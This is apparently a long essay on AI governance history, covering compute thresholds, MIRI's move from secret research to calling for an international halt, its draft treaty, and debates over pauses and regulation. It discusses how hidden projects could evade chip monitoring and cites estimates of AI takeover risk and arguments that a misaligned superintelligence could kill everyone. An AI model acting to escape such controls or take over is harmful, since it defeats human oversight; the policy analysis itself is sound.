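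Supporters of compute governance can reply that the largest developers use better algorithms too, so new and dangerous abilities should still usually appear first in the biggest runs, giving governments some time before others catch up. That delay depends on how quickly algorithms become more efficient. A hidden project limited to 10^25 operations would need a hundredfold gain in efficiency, or between six and seven doublings, to match a model that takes 10^27 today. That would take more than nine years if efficiency doubled every 17 months, and a little over three if it doubled every six months.

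Translation improved at about the faster of these rates, since a 61-fold saving in three years means a doubling roughly every six months. If the most advanced models improve that quickly, controlling chips gains much less time than the image-recognition figure suggests. The need for compute would also give the least protection against a fast takeoff in that case.

### Copying a finished model

A follower can avoid repeating the leader's work through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually larger one. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 and used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, to improve six smaller models made by other companies. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters and could run on a laptop. A threshold that counts only the operations used to train the smaller model misses nearly all the compute that made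 it capable.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Sastry and colleagues had warned that people can alter a model's behaviour, including making it less safe, with very little compute. Chip controls cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones.

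Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, though, and somebody has to train an open model before publishing it. A government that controls the large training run can therefore still impose conditions on the resulting model, such as secure storage or a test before release. That answers the objection within one country, but not if a company elsewhere publishes a dangerous model, so rules on compute would eventually need agreement between the few states whose companies can train one.

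### Spreading the work out

Distributed training might let developers train large models without a conspicuous building. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on chips spread over three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion pieces of text. Training it took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Its successor, released in May 2025, had 32 billion parameters, but Prime Intellect started from a model that another company had trained. Slow connections between sites are one of the main obstacles to distributed training, because the chips have to keep exchanging results.

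If engineers overcome that obstacle, a developer could divide a run of 10^27 operations among a hundred sites, each with 1,700 chips and using about 3 megawatts. The developer would still have to obtain 170,000 chips, though acquiring them gets easier to conceal as the market grows. A state with its own supply might manage it, but a lone hacker could not pay for the chips.

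## MIRI's turn from technical research to an international halt

In 2018, as figures on training compute were making advanced AI look like something a government could detect, MIRI moved further from politics and made most of its research private. It had begun exploring new lines of technical work the year before. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced that MIRI's results would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep them internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because publication would help make AI safer.

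### A private research programme

Soares wanted what he called deconfusion, the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He thought researchers could not yet say precisely what it would mean to aim a powerful AI at a task. He also expected an AGI built on the principles of existing systems to be too opaque to make safe. MIRI was therefore looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers.

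Soares worried that an idea for aiming an AI might also help somebody build a more powerful one, and that it could take years to find out whether it did. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding such ideas and said they thought more freely in closed rooms. Soares expected MIRI to lose recruits, donations and outside criticism if it kept its research secret.

He did not assume that MIRI would build the first AGI. He hoped to pass MIRI's understanding on to whoever did, so the plan depended on somebody persuading or compelling them to use it. Yet he wrote of MIRI's work that "we really genuinely don't mean outreach". He thought most people worried about AGI were already doing some kind of outreach, and that MIRI was better at research. That is a reasonable argument for dividing up the work and, like Muehlhauser's reasons in 2013, it does not depend on the small-team scenario.

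MIRI could keep its research secret partly because it had more money than before. It could also have used its larger budget to start political work, but it hired engineers instead. Its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022, and it turned to governments only after that. Money therefore explains little about MIRI's choices in these years.

In December 2020, Soares reported that the new research "has, at this point, largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

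### From "Death with Dignity" to *Time*

MIRI turned to politics only some time after it lost faith in its research. In a September 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky mentioned his fiction about a world that shuts down progress in computing and makes powerful computers only in one hidden base. He said that Earth "was never going to go down that route". He still saw the problem as technical, given the level of coordination he thought remotely plausible.

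On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke and MIRI had no such strategy, but his pessimism was sincere. He thought humanity was very likely doomed and that people should still try to raise the log odds of its survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling counts equally, so raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent is worth about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the goal for the sake of argument but called the talk of dying demotivating.

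Someone who counts this way has a reason to work on a treaty that will almost certainly fail, if everything else is even less likely to work. Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion in April 2022. In the comments, he told people who hoped to solve the problem through policy to first try banning gain-of-function research (experiments that make germs more dangerous). In 2001 he had set nuclear disarmament as a similar test.

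Neither test had been passed when he called for a worldwide halt eleven months later. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time*, Yudkowsky (2023) said he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI and to cap the computing power that anyone, including governments and armies, could use for training. They would lower the cap as algorithms improved.

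He also wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In a notorious passage of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that nuclear powers should be ready to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear first strikes. He replied that he meant states should be prepared to destroy such a data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons. This would not require a nuclear first strike, but it could still start a nuclear war.

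The article was the most viewed page on *Time*'s website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing, according to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter. In December, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, was one of sixteen people invited to a Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking each of them how likely AI was to end in doom.

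### Which beliefs changed

Bourgon announced in January 2024 that MIRI had changed its strategy during the previous year. Its top priority was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Communications came second, mainly to support that objective, and research would probably matter less than either. MIRI's communications plan later that year aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

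Bourgon gave two reasons. First, MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI within ten years. Second, the public and policymakers had reacted to warnings of extinction more sensibly than MIRI expected. He called this "a glimmer of hope", but still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", though less unlikely than the alternatives. Yudkowsky later said much the same, writing "There is just nothing else left" when he explained his own change of mind to a reader.

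One MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing in a footnote that MIRI was still better at research than at politics and would achieve more in the next one to three years by influencing the people who ran AI laboratories.

Neither of Bourgon's reasons was about hardware. But MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) of its proposed treaty explains that the treaty would mainly control chips because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. MIRI could have made that argument in 2018. So although the visibility of large projects made a halt conceivable, it probably didn't change MIRI's mind.

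| | Yudkowsky in 2006 | MIRI, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone make the first superintelligence safe in time? | Extremely difficult, but the best plan | Very unlikely |
| Will politics help? | Rarely, and only after decades of effort | Probably not enough, but more than expected |
| Can outsiders find a dangerous project? | No, because the raw materials are everywhere | Yes, if it needs thousands of special chips |
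| Does the first superintelligence decide the outcome? | Probably | Yes |

The last belief used to be the main argument for ignoring politics, since one careful team could save everyone by finishing first. Once MIRI stopped believing that any team could be careful enough, the same belief became an argument for stopping every team. At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research.

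Despite his old hostility to regulation, Yudkowsky asked for more of it than almost anyone else. This counts against distrust of government as the main reason MIRI neglected governance. Low expectations of politicians fit the evidence better, because MIRI gave politicians more attention when they seemed to understand the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares still wanted superintelligence eventually, and MIRI said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built it. They hoped people would use the delay to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by uploading minds, and then leave the problem of making AI safe to those smarter people. In 2000 Yudkowsky had ruled out uploading as too slow.

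### The book and the governance team

In 2024 MIRI set up a technical governance team, initially of two people. According to Stewart, its first jobs were to find weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies, answer requests for comment from bodies such as the EU and the UN, and advise policymakers. MIRI also ran a larger publicity campaign than it had ever tried before, for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that came out in September 2025.

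*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Developers train a modern AI until it performs well rather than writing its goals into it, so it may acquire goals that only coincided with good performance during training. Soares had already compared this in 2018 to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who use birth control. According to the book, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have no reason to keep humans alive, and humans could not stop it.

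The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. It was written for anyone who might put pressure on a government, whereas MIRI had for most of its history addressed people who might do technical work.

### What the draft agreement would do

That November the governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and forbids anyone to develop it. Since nobody knows how much training would produce such an AI, the treaty sets training limits far below the largest existing runs.

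| Total training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical AI |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the EU's training compute threshold and a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models in 2026. DeepSeek could not have trained V3 under it. People could keep using existing models.

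Within 120 days, each country would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and place it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are about as fast as seven B200s. Large data centres could stay where they were, in private hands, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into one and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site and would have to approve every later transfer. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips.

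The chip limit and the training limit support each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. As with Hibbard's speed limit, somebody could get around the chip limit by running a small machine for longer, but a large computation could take years.

Inspectors would also check what the monitored chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning declared jobs. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. In a talk that August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that harmless and dangerous AI work could be hard to tell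 apart.

The limits would soon fail if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after four years 16 chips could do in nine days what had taken them two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of training across scattered sites. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential.

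### Inspection and force

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, with a technical body under it to track chips and update the rules. The council would make all its decisions by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states could join the agreement, but the council could amend it without their consent.

This arrangement makes it easier for both powers to sign, since neither can be outvoted, as the Soviet Union feared it would be under the Baruch plan. But it weakens inspections. Any country can request a short-notice search of a suspected site, and if the council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours. The United States or China could therefore block a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's spies and on whistle-blowers, who would be offered asylum.

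A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hackers and military strikes. Except in emergencies, these would be a last resort. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was doing, stop when the danger had passed, and take no territory. The council would review the attack afterwards.

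These conditions make the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed more orderly but not much safer. Members promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear power might break that promise after a strike on its soil, and a country outside the agreement would not have made it. Scher and colleagues argue that states would attack anyway once they understood the danger, so it is better to agree on the rules beforehand. That is plausible, but the rules would also give a state that wanted to attack a rival a legal argument for doing so.

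### An "impossible" strategy

In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that halting a technology tends to require an impossible strategy of unanimous cooperation, which a single defector can defeat. MIRI now wants a halt but still thinks a single defector could be fatal. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

But the agreement does not need unanimous consent. MIRI responds to the objection that other countries would race ahead by arguing that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter them, or detect them if they tried, without including every state. Abecassis compares it to a military alliance between former rivals facing an urgent common threat. Everyone must comply, but the agreement could start with two governments, which would then persuade or force the rest. Yudkowsky's old classification did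 not distinguish between those who must agree and those who must obey, a distinction that is useful only if a few governments control something that every dangerous project needs.

This could be awkward in Taiwan's case, since Taiwan makes most of the chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

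Small projects are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues are confident of finding a site with 100,000 H100s, fairly confident of finding one with 10,000, and unsure about one with 1,000. They expect difficulty finding sites with fewer than 100, although the limit is 16. By their figures, a hidden group of 1,000 chips could exceed the permitted amount of computation in twelve days. But it would need 32 years to perform as many operations as a leading 2026 training run, so it would be a serious threat only with much better algorithms.

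Those algorithms might come from a group too small to notice. Scher and colleagues admit that work on a new kind of AI might involve only "a few researchers and commonly available hardware", and that MIRI's treaty would not hold up if such an approach succeeded. This same small-team scenario was once MIRI's reason to expect governments to fail.

### Objections to a halt

Some critics think a halt would also stop progress on safety. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* points out that before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and got little done, and it cites MIRI's failed research as evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because under the draft researchers could still study existing models, which are far more capable than anything available in 2019. But some problems may appear only in still more capable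 models. Scher and colleagues expect this too, and think a failed experiment with such models could be impossible to recover from.

Others hope that AI will do the safety research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI too weak to be dangerous may not be able to solve the problem, and that one able to solve it may not be trustworthy. They consider it reckless to bet everyone's life on this idea, though they do not claim it is sure to fail. They therefore want an agreement that could last for decades, but that governments could end earlier if researchers built a long record of solving safety problems.

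Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting until AI looks more dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and chips will be harder to track once there are more of them. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors must also monitor how people use it, which is much more intrusive than monitoring training. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously good enough at advancing AI research to require monitoring their use. Models have become much better at AI research since then, so the draft may already be too permissive by its own standards.

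Scher and colleagues accept that the monitoring could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, possibly fewer than ten people, might hold unlimited power. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. For anyone who doesn't, the surveillance and the limits on publishing are definite harms, meant to prevent a dictatorship that is speculative.

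The historical record is not very encouraging either. Scher and colleagues model much of the draft on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI does not think it would survive even one failure of a treaty on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that precedents show only that states can adopt such measures, not that they will work.

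They also argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, so a reader need not share MIRI's near-certainty to support one. But a halt has to reduce the risk, not just postpone it. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, its members would still have their chips and might race harder than before. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which would give other countries perhaps a decade to react to a breakout. They decided against it because they thought the benefits of existing AI were worth the extra risk.

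When they published the draft, they said that the political will for it did not exist. In its May 2026 summary, MIRI answered that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggested that a near miss or a surge of public support might change governments' minds. It also proposed starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and would track chips at home. They would then warn each other before large training runs and test ways of verifying limits together, and only after that negotiate a ban. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it is slow. Yudkowsky had warned in 2006 that political movements take decades, and in 2023 most of MIRI's researchers thought they had less than a decade.

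## What the years of neglect cost

MIRI made a worldwide halt its top priority in 2023, twenty years after Hibbard had suggested controlling AI chips. Critics say the early movement lost recruits, trust and public support in those years, and badly needed all three once governments began to listen. How much it lost depends on what anyone could have done with the time. There was far more to do after 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images.

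### Too few experts and too few plans

Some of the critics work on AI safety themselves. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what big mistakes their community had made. The seven most common complaints included ignoring policy in the past, being too insular, and supporting the leading AI companies. The experts disagreed with one another, and campaigning for a pause was also among the seven. Many of them criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to take part.

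A late start greatly reduces a field's later size if the field grows exponentially. If the number of people working on AI governance doubles every two years, a field that starts five years earlier is between five and six times as large in any later year. On that assumption, a programme like Dafoe's founded in 2012 instead of 2017 would have given governments several times as many advisers by 2023.

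But a field can only double if it finds recruits and the money to pay them, and the subject was not yet respectable enough to attract many people. A governance programme founded in 2005 would probably have stayed tiny for most of a decade. The early movement therefore lost about five useful years of growth, far fewer than the fifteen the dates suggest.

The shortage of policies is easier to document. Leung said around 2018 that Dafoe's group had no robust recommendations for the near term. Four years later, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* that whenever he asked AI policy people what the plan was, they told him somebody else was probably working on it, or "Maybe the plan is a secret." OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, and governments were soon asking for advice.

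The small field of AI governance began in earnest around 2017 and had visible effects within about six years. Leung became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute that Britain set up in 2023, and Christiano became head of AI safety at its American counterpart the next year. President Biden's executive order used thresholds for computing power, which governance researchers had spent years thinking about. This early influence is the best reason to think that a larger field would have had more.

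### Treating a slowdown as impossible

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, thought that people worried about extinction had dismissed an obvious strategy, slowing AI down, almost without discussion. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Grace (2022) complained that they judged this strategy much more harshly than technical work. They had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of people. She wrote that if Yudkowsky had taken the same "can't do attitude" towards technical safety, he would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

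Alexander had made the case against slowing down in his essay that August. He argued that campaigners would do most harm to the companies most easily shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked whether people would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048, though he admitted that he had made up the dates and that a much longer delay might be worthwhile. The companies also employed safety researchers and gave them access to the newest models, and a hostile campaign might end that cooperation. He thought an agreement with China sounded very hard, but when policy people asked him whether it was harder than the technical problem, he conceded that they had a point.

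Grace answered that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists agreed to a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA, and hardly any country allows human cloning, though no global treaty bans it. These examples show that societies sometimes resist economic pressure to develop a technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of the technologies could have given a country power over its rivals. Nuclear weapons, which are also on her list, could do so, and nine countries have them.

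She also doubted that AI was an arms race in the usual sense. In her simplest model, two players each own goods worth 10 units, and either can spend 1 unit to build a weapon. If only one player builds one, that player takes everything the other has. She then changed the rules so that building anything destroys both players' goods, first with certainty and then half the time.

| If anyone builds, the chance of disaster is | Rival holds back: you hold back | Rival holds back: you build | Rival builds: you hold back | Rival builds: you build |
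|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

A player should always build in the top row, never build in the bottom row, and copy the other player in the middle row. With these payoffs, the middle row covers any chance of disaster between 45 and 90 per cent. The median machine-learning researcher in a survey Grace cited put the chance that AI would destroy humanity much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent. But in the model, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, the lower limit falls from 45 to about 8 per cent, which is within the survey range.

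The upper limit stays at 90 per cent, however, so a player whose rival is already building should still build unless disaster is nearly certain. Alexander's worry about China therefore has force as long as the two sides do not talk. Grace argued that they could. If only China's progress stopped the United States from slowing down, China was in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

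Some of Grace's replies address objections dating from the Singularity Institute's first plans. Yudkowsky had expected Congress to pass unworkable rules because it did not understand AI. Grace thought that uninformed rules still work well for slowing things down, usually by accident, because obstructing an activity takes far less knowledge than steering it. She is right about a broad halt, but a clumsy rule in one country could still push the work towards less careful developers, as Alexander feared, or obstruct safety research as well.

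She suspected that some of the resistance had little to do with strategy. People hoped to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring, disliked looking like Luddites, or did not want conflict with friends who worked at AI companies. They could have these motives without believing in the small-team scenario. By 2022 it was clear that large companies were building the most advanced AI, yet the people she knew still avoided the subject.

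An open letter called for a pause in March 2023, and MIRI began to seek a halt that year. Such a quick change suggests that habit had been part of the obstacle. But ChatGPT had also alarmed many people by then, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to Grace. If somebody had written her essay in 2015, it would at least have started the argument about which kinds of slowing were practical. Many people were having that argument for the first time when the pause letter came out.

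### Secrecy and the public

MIRI kept most of its research private from 2018, and some governance researchers also discussed strategy in unpublished documents. As a result, the two groups misunderstood each other. In some of these documents, governance researchers assumed that developers could make a competitive AI safe with a reasonable amount of extra effort, so the main task was to stop them from neglecting safety. Many technical researchers had come to doubt this and thought the world might have to stop AI development. Open publication would have exposed the disagreement sooner.

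Outsiders also had reason to wonder what the movement wanted. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that governments were becoming less competent, so a delay might only leave the decision to worse decision-makers. He wrote that slowing AI down made sense for people who planned to take power themselves and needed more time. Several readers pointed out that most people who want a delay want it for technical research, which makes his reading unkind, but a group that keeps its strategy private cannot easily refute such suspicions.

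Soares defended secrecy on the grounds that safety research might also help somebody build a stronger AI. Governance research carries a similar risk, because a frank discussion of how a state could win an AI race may encourage a state to try. This is a good reason to withhold particular results, but people who want governments to act still have to tell them what they want done.

While these discussions went on in private, the public heard about AI mostly from other people. Writers and actors worried about their jobs, civil liberties groups about surveillance, and parents about chatbots. Grace thought the early movement had overestimated how hard it would be to reach people outside it. She could not remember having trouble explaining the risk to strangers, and mentioned taxi drivers and a make-up artist who was already quite alarmed. This is weak evidence, because strangers are often polite,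 but the movement had hardly tested its belief that the public would be hard to reach. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* was still arguing in 2026 that a broader base might be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

### The case for having waited

Campaigners for AI regulation in 2005 would have found almost nothing to regulate. Even in 2012, AlexNet ran on two graphics cards of the kind people bought for video games. MIRI and FHI could each afford only a few researchers in their early years, and hiring a lobbyist would have meant one fewer. Campaigners would have had to ask voters and legislators to act against a machine that nobody knew how to build.

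An early law might also have regulated the wrong thing. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI mainly by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. If a draft from 2021 needed such a large change within two years, one from 2005 would have needed more. Hibbard's proposal would have required every powerful learning machine to pursue human happiness.

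The European example also supports the other side, because a flawed draft can be worth having if people can change it before it takes effect. The Act was already under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared, so Europe had a bill to amend, a timetable and officials who knew the subject. The United States had none of these and still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

Fear of a military race kept some people away from governments. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor argued that for a century the US government had responded to every powerful new technology by developing it for war, and would do the same with AI once activists convinced it that AI mattered. In a LessWrong discussion of the same title, one reader recalled that worries about military use were why "we" mostly did not approach the government until two or three years earlier. Another said this was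 the belief they most wished the movement had not held ten years before, because the movement might then have tried something that worked better.

Fear of starting a race is a more respectable reason for silence than contempt for politicians, and it applies whether AI comes from a small team or a large company. But silence could prevent a race only while nobody else told governments that AI was powerful. Companies were always going to tell them, since they wanted contracts, electricity and protection from foreign competitors. By staying away, the people most worried about safety mainly ensured that officials heard about the military and commercial benefits first.

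### How early warnings helped to start AI companies

The most serious argument against more publicity is that some of the people reached by the early publicity went on to fund or found AI companies. Landau-Taylor writes that Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, was a Singularity Institute donor who met one of the company's founders at an Institute event. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to AI safety, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference, and within a year they helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI safety researchers then started Anthropic, and Alexander wrote that most of the $580 million it raised in 2022 came from rationalists and effective altruists.

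Landau-Taylor says he foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, whether their warnings might inspire people to speed up the research. By his account, both agreed this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

People worried about AI also contributed to the technology. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj points to Christiano and Amodei's work on training models with human feedback, which turned programs that only continued a text into useful assistants. Scaling laws, which Amodei also worked on, made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. Henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. *What just happened?*, a history of how alignment research came to boost AI's capabilities at the three companies, also doesn't claim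 with confidence that the acceleration was bad for the world. But it argues that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated aims should not be trusted with great power.

Some of the acceleration would surely have happened anyway. Researchers in Toronto built AlexNet and a team at Google invented the transformer, and neither needed a theory of superintelligence. But OpenAI was willing to spend far more on large language models than its competitors thought sensible, and its success made them follow. The founders' early interest in superintelligence almost certainly had something to do with this, though no one knows by how many years it sped up AI development.

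Warning governments would not necessarily have been as harmful. The early warnings mostly reached investors and programmers, many of whom concluded that a careful group should build AI first. In a May 2015 email that later came out in court, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. This was Yudkowsky's local strategy with much more money. Altman had considered a halt but dismissed it in a sentence, as most people in the movement did. The warnings did harm because they were combined with the belief that politics was hopeless, which more serious work on governance would have challenged.

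A government that took the same warning seriously might have raced too, but unlike a company, it could also have imposed the same rules on every developer in its territory.

### What happened when people tried

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Earlier attempts to persuade Hinton would probably have failed, because he became alarmed only when he saw what language models could do. The statement proposed no particular policy, and a more specific statement would have had fewer signatures.

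Earlier governance work might have produced a bill for Congress to consider in May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured a new agency to license the most powerful models. Senators from both parties were receptive, but nobody had a detailed and widely supported draft for them to take up. This is the most plausible case of a missed opportunity, though a draft might not have been enough. Privacy campaigners had had experts and model bills for decades, and Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

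That November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models, and Bengio was put in charge of an international scientific report. Earlier governance work had trained some of the people who advised on these efforts. More of it would have helped governments decide what to test for and what to do if a model failed.

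Earlier work on governance would probably not have turned the Bletchley Declaration into a treaty. The governments had come to discuss the risks and were far from accepting limits, and their interest did not last. At the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general declaration.

California came closer to a binding law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors from 2026. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Both houses passed the bill, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin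 Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied to them whether or not they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. That September he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but relied mainly on transparency. If the experts' report had existed two years earlier, Wiener might have started with something like SB 53 and saved a year.

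More research is less likely to have saved the stronger bill. Newsom accepted a size threshold a year later, so his first objection cannot have been decisive. The companies' opposition to liability and the fear of driving them out of California probably mattered more. A large group of voters who cared could have outweighed both. SB 1047's supporters had favourable polls but no such group, so the failure to build a public following was probably the effect of neglect that mattered most here.

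### Political support by 2026

Americans became more worried about AI without decades of campaigning. In YouGov polls, the share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. In another YouGov poll that June, 43 per cent were concerned that AI could cause human extinction. The old belief that ordinary people could never grasp the danger looks wrong. But people who tell pollsters they are concerned may still vote on prices or immigration. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about 1 per cent mentioned AI.

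Diplomats have moved more slowly. By the middle of 2026 the G7, a group of rich democracies, was prioritising child safety among the risks from AI. Its ministers' declaration covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but not people losing control of AI, the danger that most worries the AI safety movement. The United Nations received 1,534 submissions for its Global Dialogue on governing AI. More than 200 called for "red lines", but only about 7 per cent raised loss of control, and fewer than 1 per cent mentioned extinction or anything comparable.

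Many people in AI safety now think that a lack of political will is the main obstacle. When organisers of a summit surveyed the field's leaders in February 2026, advocacy, policy and governance came out as the top priorities. Supporters of this view argue that companies are not taking even the cheap precautions researchers already know about, so more research will achieve little until somebody forces companies to act. The old preference for research persists even within governance. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small lobbying group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates.

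Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has tried to estimate how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the risk at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as it is, and about 19 per cent under a strong and well-run international agreement. He had earlier given 7 per cent for the second figure, which shows how uncertain such estimates are. Those who stress how much political will matters tend to assume that governments will want the right things once they are worried. Landau-Taylor's warning about military projects applies to them as much as it did to the early movement.

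In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, set out the most detailed plan so far in *AI 2040*. Plan A is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and electricity use, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can inspect.

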